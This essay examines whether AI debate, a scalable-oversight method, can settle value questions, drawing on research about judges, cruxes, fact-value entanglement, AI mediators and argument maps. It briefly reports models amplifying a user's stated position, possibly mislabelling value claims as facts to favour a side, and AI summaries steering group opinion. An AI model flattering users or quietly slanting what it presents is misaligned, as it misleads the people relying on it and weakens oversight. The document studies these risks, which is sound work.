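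*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) explicitly states this line of research's assumption that "our true preferences are encoded by a function" that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. A function gives exactly one answer to each question. In the paper's model, each judge defines one such function, so the two helmet judges have different ground truths. This avoids contradiction, but it assumes that each judge has settled preferences to discover. Sugden's objection to reflective equilibrium also applies to this assumption.

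Earlier proofs also treat the debaters as if they already knew the judge. In the model by Lechner and colleagues, they have to learn the judge's function from the verdicts. In some cases they cannot learn it if each tries to win, but can learn it with only a few mistakes if they cooperate. On some problems, the debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but need on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels can be handled with little more than k extra mistakes in the long run.

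A judge of value questions will surely give some verdicts that conflict with their own standards, because they are tired or a photograph moved them. The problem would be worse if the two helmet judges took turns. No single function fits both judges' verdicts, so one judge's verdicts would have to count as errors in the model whenever the two disagreed.

### Weighing many considerations

A policy may have dozens of advantages and drawbacks, but a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations can be added together. If Alice lists forty scores and their sum is wrong, at least one score is wrong or missing, and Bob can point to it. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this would work when considerations combine in more complicated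 ways.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out what happens without summaries. In their model, two debaters take turns revealing facts, N each, to a judge who draws the correct inference from each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the right answer. If it depends on N + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, the right answer might be yes only if all N + 1 facts hold. The honest debater can then reveal only N of them, and the opponent just has to avoid revealing the remaining one.

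The results are better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, which Kovařík and Carey think is often a fair approximation of weighing pros and cons. Each debater presents their strongest points, and the error is the difference between what the two sides leave out, which can still be large. For example, a new road might slightly shorten journeys for forty towns, worth 1 point each in its favour, and destroy three villages, worth 8 points each against it. With every point counted, the road scores 40 − 24 = 16. If each side can make only three arguments, it scores 3 − 24 = −21, and the judge rejects it.

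A summary would solve this if the considerations could be added up, because the debater defending the road could list all forty benefits and challenge the opponent to find a false one. But some people deny that any number of slightly shorter journeys could make up for destroying a village, and on their view the proposed method has no clear way to combine the considerations. The judge therefore has to settle a disputed ethical question before knowing whether this kind of debate is suitable.

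Kovařík and Carey mention the choice between two immigration policies as a question that debate might address. They measure a debate's error by how far its answer is from the truth, but they take that measure of distance as given, so anyone applying their framework to immigration policy would have to supply one.

Considerations can also overlap. Ten objections to the helmet law might all come from the same dislike of paternalism, and a judge who counted them separately would give that dislike too much weight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in AI safety research, much of which has no clear criteria for success and is prone to systematic errors of human judgment. An online version warns that debate may not work for such tasks because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving co-wrote the paper,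 so an inventor of debate considers this problem unsolved even for technical research. It is unlikely to be easier in ethics, where people also disagree about how much each consideration matters.

### What a guarantee relative to the judge is worth

Defenders of debate can concede most of this and reply that a guarantee relative to the judge's standards is still worth having, because debate can protect people from deception without telling them what to value. If the first helmet judge rejects the law because somebody lied about how many deaths it would prevent, the judge has made a mistake by their own standards, and debate could have prevented it. Irving and Askell's standard, idealized reflection, is also relative to the judge.

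That reply is right about lies, but it doesn't close the gap between the answers people give now, which the theorems use, and the answers they would give after reflection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two, arguing that if "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify a solution, two debaters and a fixed amount of human judgment could verify it too. Developers could therefore write instructions for the reflection, such as testing a principle against thousands of cases and looking for bias in each judgment. Debate would then check the result without anyone carrying out all the steps.

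This is a good answer when reflection means applying standards a person already has. But reflection can also change those standards, as it did when Oona gave up part of her view on taxes, while the oracle's answers in the proof are fixed. The instructions could ask raters what they would think after hearing certain arguments, which the debaters could supply. However, a rater who spends ten minutes on a summary of years of reflection is mostly guessing where those years would have led.

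The guarantee is also less useful when the verdict affects other people. In the helmet law example, each judge would impose their own priorities on every motorcyclist in the country, so whoever appoints the judge effectively chooses the law. A panel might be fairer, but somebody would have to decide how to combine its members' verdicts.

How much the guarantee matters depends on how much the judges' values differ. If every plausible judge put a weight of more than 0.6 on welfare, protecting them from lies about the accident figures would settle the helmet question. If their weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, they could still disagree about helmets even if they agreed on every fact.

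## The case for debating the facts and leaving the values to people

AI debate can't settle how the two helmet judges should weigh welfare against liberty, but it may help establish what a helmet law would do. One proposal is therefore to debate only the facts a decision depends on and let people decide how much each consequence matters.

This requires finding the cruxes, which are the points that would change a person's conclusion if they were settled differently. In a debate about a helmet law, the number of deaths it would prevent could be a factual crux, and how much those deaths matter compared with riders' freedom could be a value crux. Debaters can skip any disputed point that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

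### How to find the cruxes

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method called "double crux" to people who disagree. Suppose two people are arguing about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim that they disagree about and that matters to both of them, such as the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. This is a double crux if the supporter would give up on uniforms were it false, and the opponent would accept them were it true. Ideally the new claim is more concrete than the original. If it is still too vague to check, they look for another crux beneath it, and keep going until they reach something they can research or test.

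The method depends on both people admitting that they might be wrong and showing each other where their beliefs are weakest. CFAR points out that people in an ordinary argument have a reason to hide these weak points, because their opponents could attack them. AI debaters have the same reason, because their training rewards them for winning. The method also assumes that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, even whether orange is a better colour than green, so it doesn't treat value cruxes separately. In *Double Crux*, a handbook version of the method, Sabien calls it preliminary and tentative.

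An adaptation for AI debate might go as follows:

1. Each debater says which option it supports and what would make it concede. The opponent can add cruxes that it left out.
2. The debaters make each crux as concrete as they can and label it as factual or value. They split any crux that is a mixture. If they can't agree on a label, people decide.
3. They debate the factual cruxes. The judge answers each one, giving a range if the evidence is weak.
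4. The judge states a conditional conclusion, such as "choose A if the law would save at least 50 lives a year, or if you care more about safety than freedom".
5. Whoever is responsible for the decision settles any value cruxes that still affect it.

The judge would have to penalize a debater who named a crux, lost the argument about it and then claimed it had never mattered. Otherwise, debaters would learn to name cruxes they didn't mind losing.

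### When the facts make the value dispute irrelevant

Suppose a health system pays up to £30,000 for each healthy year a treatment adds, and a new drug for a severe illness costs £60,000 per patient. Some people want the system to give health gains for the severely ill 1.7 times the usual weight, and others want it to weight everyone's gains equally. The debaters disagree about how many healthy years the drug adds.

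| Healthy years added | Cost per healthy year | Cost with gains counted 1.7 times | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | £75,000 | £44,118 | Reject either way |
| 1.2 | £50,000 | £29,412 | Depends on the weight |
| 2.4 | £25,000 | £14,706 | Buy either way |

If all gains count equally, the drug has to add at least 60,000 ÷ 30,000 = 2 healthy years. With the extra weight, it needs to add only 2 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.18 years. The dispute about the severely ill therefore matters only if the true figure is between 1.18 and 2. If a debate could show that the drug adds only 0.8 years, or that it adds 2.4, nobody would have to settle the moral question to make this decision.

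At 1.2 years, people do have to settle how much priority the severely ill should get, and quite precisely. Agreeing that they should come first isn't enough, since even a weight of 1.6 would bring the cost down only to £31,250, which is still over the limit. The evidence may also be too weak to show whether the figure is nearer 1.1 or 1.3 years. The health system would then have to decide how much risk of wasting money to accept, which is another value question.

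This example works neatly because the health system has already made some of the value judgments. It chose the £30,000 limit and decided what counts as a healthy year, including how much to deduct for a year spent in pain or in a wheelchair. Two debaters could have the same data on survival and symptoms and still disagree about whether the drug adds 0.8 healthy years or 1.2, because they disagree about how bad the symptoms are. A judge who treated this as a factual crux would be settling a value question without realizing it.

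### Words that mix facts and values

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that facts and values were often entangled in this way. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he discussed the word "cruel". A historian who reports that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion seems to be making a factual claim, but to call someone cruel is usually also to condemn them. Philosophers call such concepts "thick".

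Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description, such as "causing great suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval. Surgeons caused terrible suffering before there were anaesthetics, but they weren't usually being cruel. A person needs some grasp of what is wrong with cruelty to work out which acts count as cruel. If Putnam is right, debaters can't first establish whether a policy is cruel and then ask people whether cruelty is bad.

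The word "safe" causes a more practical problem, because whether a drug is safe depends both on how many patients it harms and on how much harm is acceptable given the illness it treats. If the judge resolves a supposedly factual crux by calling the drug safe, the people meant to decide about values may never learn that the judge has already decided for them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also concedes that developers can't cleanly separate facts from values when they build machine learning models.

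Supporters of the proposal can reply that a rough separation may still be useful. Putnam rejected the idea of an absolute gulf between facts and values, but he accepted that distinguishing them could help for some purposes. The debaters could replace "safe" with "causes one extra stroke for every 1,000 patients in the first year", and people could then say whether that was acceptable. CFAR similarly advises using numbers where possible and talking about what someone could observe instead of what is good or bad.

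I think this reply succeeds for "safe" but only partly for "cruel".

Debaters could measure how often caged hens break bones and how long they spend in pain. People might accept all the measurements and still disagree about whether it is cruel to keep a hen that feels no pain in a cage too small for it to spread its wings. That dispute belongs with the value cruxes, and so does the choice of what to measure. A debater would have a reason to object when its opponent presented a value judgment as a fact, but only if the judgment hurt the debater's own case. If both debaters used the same loaded measure, the judge might never notice the value judgment in it.

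### People who accept the facts and keep their views

Even if debate settles the facts, people may not change their minds about policy. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years, in which correct information about the number of immigrants made people's estimates more accurate but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. Americans greatly overestimate this number. In an earlier study that Sides describes in Good Authority, they put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%.

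In a working paper, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) give details of the first four experiments. Two surveys in 2010 had 1,863 non-Hispanic respondents in total. Some guessed how many of every 100 people in the country were born abroad, some guessed and then learned that the answer was about 12, some received the information without guessing, and a control group did neither. Respondents then said whether immigration should rise or fall, on a five-point scale. Those who received the information were 0.10 points more restrictive than those who only guessed, a difference small enough to be chance. A correction had made people more restrictive in 2006, but information had made them less restrictive in 2008. In the 2010 surveys, the effect of a correction didn't depend on how wrong people's guesses had been.

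Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found a similar pattern during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, some respondents read an article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and others read a version with a fact-check citing FBI statistics. Among Trump supporters in the smaller sample, the average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 out of 5 without the fact-check, 3.31 with it, and about 3.6 when the article also included a rebuttal from Trump's campaign chairman. But the fact-check had no significant effect on opinions of Trump. In a second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, a fact-check corrected beliefs about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio. Five days later, it had made no difference to how people planned to vote.

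These results are less damaging to the proposal than they may seem. Nyhan and colleagues measured support for a candidate, not views on crime policy, and someone can sensibly support a candidate who is wrong about crime. A person who wants less immigration because of its effect on wages or culture has no obvious reason to change their mind on learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may cause their mistaken estimates, not the other way round. In both studies the researchers chose which fact to correct, and many respondents' views may not have depended on it.

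More worryingly, people may replace their cruxes when the facts go against them. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, call this shifting the goalposts. They asked 962 Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, and what share should be allowed to receive them. Some then learned that the true figure was about 15%. People accepted the correction, but those who had overestimated the figure didn't become more favourable to immigration. Among those who had overestimated it most, people who saw the correction thought that about 34% should be allowed food stamps, compared with 43% in the control group.

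Rovelo and colleagues rightly treat this as only suggestive evidence. The effect wasn't statistically significant among everyone who had overestimated, and the researchers hadn't planned to look at the worst overestimators separately. People may also have lowered their answers simply because they had just read a low number. But everyone had stated an acceptable share before the experiment began, so asking people for their standards in advance may not be enough to hold them to those standards.

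Other studies have found that facts can change policy views. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) gave people a large set of facts on both sides of the gun control debate and a small reward for learning them. The study had 1,011 participants, and those who learned the facts moved towards more moderate views. The effect was still visible a month later. The choice of facts may matter too. *Immigration is difficult* suggests that explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally is a more promising way to change policy preferences than correcting beliefs about the number of immigrants. A debate is more like the gun control study than a one-sentence correction, since it presents facts from both sides and is meant to focus on the ones that matter.

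Supporters of the proposal still shouldn't promise that it will produce agreement. It is most likely to affect decisions where an institution has committed in advance. If the health system announces before the debate what it will do at 0.8, 1.2 and 2.4 healthy years, a corrected estimate changes what the system buys, even if no one's attitudes change. Officials who disliked the result could still try to raise the £30,000 limit, but they would have to do it publicly.

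### Whether language models can sort the disagreements

For a long debate, an AI system would probably have to find and label the cruxes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used a language model to label online posts as making claims of fact, value or policy. It gave each post one label, which is too crude for this purpose because a policy claim such as "The health system should buy the drug" depends on both facts and values.

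In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) came closer to what the proposal needs. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models analysed each argument separately and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. They then compared speakers who disagreed and looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

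For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The models found that the two men disagreed on two causal questions: whether the gains would be widely shared, and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. The models also found two value disagreements: whether the change was desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that was good on average still called for urgent action. Debate might make progress on the causal questions, while people would decide the value questions.

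The sorting was less useful for a disagreement about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion chatbot company, argued that such chatbots reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that a relationship with an AI system could replace a human one, but he didn't dispute the measurements, so more data on loneliness wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Most of the root disagreements on existential risk, by contrast, were about forecasts and causes.

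Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. The models had to infer the missing premises from the rest of the argument. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But a reviewer can confirm only that an inferred value makes sense of what the speaker said, and several values might do that equally well, whereas the judge in a debate could ask which one was meant.

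Models seem to be much worse at predicting what their own conclusions will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts, including forecasts of 59 college basketball games. A model forecast each game nine times and, without seeing those forecasts, predicted which factual questions they would differ on. For one game it predicted that free throws would matter, but the forecasts actually differed on points such as whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The researchers pooled the predicted and actual points of difference and grouped those that meant the same thing. Only 13% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39% when they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random.

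This is a problem for the first step of the procedure, where each debater says what would make it concede. A debater might give a plausible list that has little to do with what decides the outcome. Reber and colleagues recommend generating many answers to the same question and comparing them, at least for important decisions. For the drug, this could mean running a dozen debates and seeing which claims separate those that end in "buy" from those that end in "reject". The results may not carry over fully, because the models were fairly small and the study gave trivial and important cruxes equal weight. The study also looked only for cruxes about verifiable facts, so nobody knows whether models are better at predicting value cruxes.

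The model doing the sorting could also favour one side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on contested questions. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it and two declined to reach a verdict. When the researchers told the models which side to argue, all six argued either side at full strength, with no measurable trace of their own position. Models may therefore be better suited to arguing an assigned side than to giving neutral advice. The study didn't test sorting, but a model that favoured a drug could help the drug's case by labelling "the drug is safe" as a fact. Using models from several developers would help only if they didn't share a bias, so people would need to check at least some of the labels.

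## The case for using debates to lay out considerations, not to decide

In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older patients and overlooked how urgently some people needed a kidney. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* recounts how public consultations led to a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patients' groups widely praised the change, but the process took 20 years.

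Two AI debaters could probably raise most of the same objections in an afternoon. On this view, debate is useful for collecting such arguments when a question depends on values. Someone would turn the transcripts into an organized account of the reasons for each option, the objections to them and the points still in dispute. The account would give no verdict, and the people responsible for the decision would read it and make up their own minds. Nobody would have to sort the arguments into facts and values first, so a word like "cruel" would cause less trouble. The account could record that the two sides disagree about whether it is cruel to keep a hen in a small cage.

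A verdict on a question with no verifiable answer mostly adds the judge's own priorities, and an AI judge may also hide that people disagree. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people, such as whether it is rude to bite your nails in public, and whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Five models answered the questions directly, with the option of calling them debatable, and also judged three-round debates, with the option of declaring a tie. On controversial public questions, the models declared ties 35 to 75 percentage points less often than they gave neutral answers when asked directly.

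The debates don't seem to have made the models take sides. When the models compared two short answers without a debate, they declared even fewer ties on these questions. The share of ties also depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Across the whole set of questions, it was about 10% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and more than 60% for a small Llama model, whichever models had debated. This is a reason to use the debates without asking a model for a verdict. However, the models date from 2024, and the neutral answers were partly due to the prompt, since GPT-4o often picked a side when it wasn't given a neutral option. Neutrality also isn't always appropriate, for example on the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, which was in the set.

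AI companies are arguing about who should decide. In November 2026, Axios reported on a clash over handing decisions to AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*), and Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of the company's views and wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

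### One line of argument is not enough

Debate in its original form is badly suited to laying out considerations, because Irving and colleagues designed it to follow a single line of argument, as in the vacation example. With five options for each statement, a debate of six statements could go 5⁶ = 15,625 ways, and the reader sees one of them.

That is efficient when the aim is a verdict, but the debaters choose the line of argument that is most convincing to one judge. If that judge doesn't care how long patients have waited for a kidney, neither debater has a reason to mention waiting times, although another reader might think them decisive. An account for many readers has to include arguments that wouldn't persuade some judges.

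Developers could start by running many debates on each question, with different opening answers and with judges who have different priorities. Suppose each debate has a 10% chance of raising a particular consideration. The chance that no debate raises it is about 12% with twenty debates and about 0.5% with fifty. This assumes the debates are independent, but copies of one model may all overlook the same thing.

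*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem on a public website where AI agents give opinions on behalf of absent users. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. It would therefore make sense to ask people what matters to them before the debates begin, and to have the debaters address their answers.

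The rules would also have to change so that a debater can open a second line of argument without giving up the first, instead of losing for changing course. Debaters could earn points for any consideration that is new to the account, survives the opponent's challenge and matters to at least some readers. Without the last two conditions, they would learn to pad the account with trivia.

The account should also record concessions. If a debater arguing for priority by age admits that the policy would leave some urgent cases to die, readers can be fairly confident of that point, because the debater had a strong incentive to dispute it. Debaters would make such admissions only if the scoring penalized them less for conceding a sound point than for contesting it and losing.

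### What readers gain from argument maps

A branching debate is easier to follow as an argument map, a diagram that links each claim to the reasons for it and the objections against it. People already build such maps together on the website Kialo, which *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes. A discussion there starts from a statement such as "All public bathrooms should be gender neutral", and users attach pros and cons to it and to each other's claims. Large discussions soon contain more than anyone can read. A survey of online deliberation, *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), reports that users of one mapping system needed a lot of help from moderators to fit their ideas into the map, and moved their ordinary conversations elsewhere. AI debaters could place the ideas in the map instead, which would remove one of the main difficulties.

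There is some evidence that maps improve reasoning. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers on subjects such as abortion. By the end, the students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on a reasoning test for law school applicants, while a comparison group improved by 0.5. But Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the students received detailed feedback every week, so the maps may account for only part of the gain. The students also made the maps themselves, and someone given a finished map may learn less.

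Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested finished maps. They gave 204 people puzzles along with an AI model's reasoning, either as a map or as text with the same content. On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw the map were about 20 percentage points less likely than those who read the text to follow the model when it was wrong. They also found their format more tiring and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, people liked the map more, but it made them worse at knowing when to trust the model. Readers' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which format helps them. All the puzzles had right answers, so the study shows only that a map can help people notice a bad step in an argument. That would be useful in a moral argument too, but it isn't the same as making a better moral decision.

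### Systems that aim for agreement

The best-tested AI system for discussing divisive questions is the Habermas Machine, a mediator described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). About five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the drafts that do best. The participants rank these drafts and criticize the winner, and the system writes a new set in response.

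In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were paid extra for popular statements but weren't professionals. Groups also moved closer to agreement, with the gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal growing by about eight percentage points on average. This didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average but had about 36% of the influence on the revised statements.

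A statement that everyone can endorse is different from an account of their disagreements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Someone deciding on the voting age might learn more from the participants' opinions and criticisms than from the final statement. The machine also doesn't check facts, so the statement may repeat the participants' mistakes. Low and colleagues, whose website also produces consensus statements, compared ten ways of writing them. None was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on, although AI models did the scoring and the comparison used only ten discussions.

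AI systems can also seek agreement with each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which two models with different answers look for the crux of their disagreement. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and judges. On expert-level questions with known answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates and 57.0% when the two models gave separate advice without interacting. The advantage was largest for the weakest judges, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

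The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer. Most of the judges' remaining errors therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. On a value question, nobody could tell such a trap from a real resolution. If two models agreed that kidneys should go to the youngest patients, their agreement might reflect only similar training. The history of the discussion would be more useful than the agreement, because it shows each model's first answer, the crux of the disagreement and which argument changed a model's answer. Ordinary debaters have little reason to provide a similar record of their concessions.

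### Steering without a verdict

Whoever selects and arranges the considerations can influence readers as much as a verdict would, and readers may not notice. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarized opinions from 300 people on each of ten questions, and the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The order of the arguments may also matter. Even an accurate summary can have a large effect if enough people rely on it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a biased AI system that rewrites people's posts can shift the opinion a whole group settles on.

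The Habermas Machine's results are a reason to take this seriously, because large changes in what people wanted followed the use of a system designed to find common ground. Tessler and colleagues used it in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, and they think the deliberation persuaded people. They may be right, but their test looked at which side the statements favoured, and a statement can also influence people through what it leaves out.

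Adding a verdict wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge also sees only the arguments that the debaters selected. Debate offers some protection, since each debater will protest if the account omits its best point. The protection fails when neither side wants to raise a point. Two debaters arguing over how to ration kidneys may never mention that a campaign to recruit more donors could do more good than either policy. Readers should therefore be able to add arguments themselves. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a system that allows this, using a language model to build the argument maps. Publishing the full transcripts would also let outsiders check what the account left out.

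### Training without verdicts

Without verdicts, the debaters seem to have nothing to learn from. Developers could use verdicts in training without showing them to readers, but the debaters would then learn which arguments persuade the training judges and neglect those that matter only to other people.

It may be better to reward the account itself. The Habermas Machine's second model learned from participants' ratings, which shows that people's reactions can train a system on questions with no agreed answer. People on each side of a question could rate whether the account states their view fairly. Developers could also ask a large and varied panel for every consideration they can think of, hide the list from the debaters, and count how many the debates find. This count could be checked even though the decision can't be, but it would give no credit for a good argument that the panel had missed.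 Ratings also have risks, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that rewarding endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements.

The same essay suggests using debate to check the mediator's work. Nobody can easily compare a statement with the 1,000 opinions behind it, but a debater could point to an invented opinion or an objection that the statement ignores. Debate is better supported for largely factual disputes like these.

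Using debates to lay out considerations doesn't help much with the small value judgments that AI systems make constantly, such as whether to mention a rare side effect to an anxious patient. Nobody can read an account of the considerations before every reply, so developers would still need another way to train the system's judgment. The approach is more realistic for decisions like kidney allocation, which are important and rare enough for people to spend days on them.

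### From a list to a decision

Even then, someone who reads forty good points about kidney allocation may be no closer to a decision. They still have to work out how much each point matters and whether some are the same point in different words. A list can also make weak considerations look as important as strong ones.

Software can let readers set the weights themselves and see how the result changes. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that displays a model's stated reasoning as an argument map. In its example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request this month to review a paper. The first map leaves the reasons for accepting unconnected to the conclusion, so a panel of AI judges rejects it and the model repairs it. The new map gives acceptance a score of 40%. The researcher has more free time than the model assumed and raises the strength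 of that consideration from 0.60 to 0.90, which increases the score to 52%. For a public decision, the software could show how much each weight would have to change to put a different option ahead, so that readers could see which of their disagreements were worth discussing.

Such scores bring back part of what the proposal was meant to avoid. The software needs a formula for combining the arguments, and the choice of formula can favour one option. The model can also change the map. After the researcher submitted the new weight with a note answering an objection, the model dropped that objection and the score rose again, to 63%. This second rise was nearly half of the total increase. The change to the map was reasonable in this case, but Nowak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users notice unreasonable changes.

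## Is there a right answer for debate to reach?

Someone who adjusts the weights in an argument map can see how the result changes, but not whether a given setting is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether value questions have correct answers and what would make an answer correct. Each of the main views in metaethics, the field that studies these questions, implies a different account of what a debate could achieve.

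Philosophers disagree about what would make a moral claim true. One such claim is that it is wrong to keep hens in cages too small for them to spread their wings, even if the cages make eggs cheaper. A moral realist thinks that at least some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, even after reflection. On an ideal-observer view, caging hens is wrong if a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. A constructivist thinks that moral truths are the results of a suitable process of reflection that starts from people's actual attitudes. A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a particular society. An error theorist thinks that people use moral claims to try to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. On this view, it is false that caging hens is wrong and also false that anyone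 has a duty to do it.

| View | The honest debater wins if the judge picks | What debate could converge to | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | The answer that is true whatever anyone thinks | One answer for all judges | Judges settle on a false answer and nothing reveals it |
| Ideal observer | The answer an informed, impartial observer would give | One answer, if all such observers would agree | The judge's ignorance or partiality survives the debate |
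| Constructivism | The answer that proper reflection would give | One answer for all those whose reflection would end in the same place | The debate changes the judge's values in a way that proper reflection wouldn't |
| Relativism | The answer that the relevant standard implies | One answer for each standard | The judge misapplies the standard, or applies it to people with a different one |
| Error theory | "Neither option is right or wrong" | Agreement on the facts and on what people want | The judge declares one option morally right |

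Anti-realists can still hold that some opinions about value are wrong. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, counts constructivism as anti-realist because it makes moral truth depend on people's attitudes. But she points out that on such a view a person can be wrong if their present judgment wouldn't survive reflection. Irving and Askell's standard of idealized reflection allows for error in much the same way.

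### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a 2020 survey in which 62.1% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. A more detailed question offered five options, and respondents could choose more than one. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.6% favoured naturalist realism (the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact), 26.6% non-naturalism (the view that they are not), 20.8% constructivism, 10.6% expressivism (the view that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts) and 5.3% error theory.

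These figures are a rough guide, because only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and about 80% of those identified with the analytic tradition. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat majority opinion as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points, though switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

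In the same survey, 48.0% of respondents thought it was permissible to eat both animals and animal products, 26.5% objected only to eating animals, and 18.4% objected to both. If this question has a true answer, as realists believe, about half or more of these philosophers have missed it. Most of them don't specialize in ethics, but arguing is part of their job, so skill in argument doesn't seem to be enough to bring people to the same moral view.

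### If the truth doesn't depend on the judge

Debate largely takes as given the judge's basic moral judgments, such as the belief that pain is bad whoever feels it. A moral realist who trusts the verdict therefore has to believe that those judgments tend to match the moral facts.

Street argues that realists can't explain why people's moral opinions would match moral facts that don't depend on those opinions. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. These attitudes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Natural selection probably didn't act on moral opinions directly, but it shaped simpler tendencies that humans share with other animals, and those shaped the opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that the situation sometimes called for killing another man's children, and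 human morality would probably look very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative but thinks the outline is fairly secure.

A realist could say that this history had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares that to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. On that view, people could have ended up with true moral beliefs only by an extraordinary coincidence. Or the realist could say that noticing moral truths helped people survive, which Street calls the tracking account. She thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who feel that a child's danger demands a response will protect the child and leave more descendants, whether or not the feeling corresponds to a moral fact.

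Street argues that reflection can't correct for evolution's influence if evolution distorted nearly all our moral judgments, because reflection always tests some of those judgments against others. People would be using "contaminated tools". Debate has the same limitation. A debater who defends hens by reminding the judge how much a dog's suffering matters is using one judgment shaped by evolution to criticize another.

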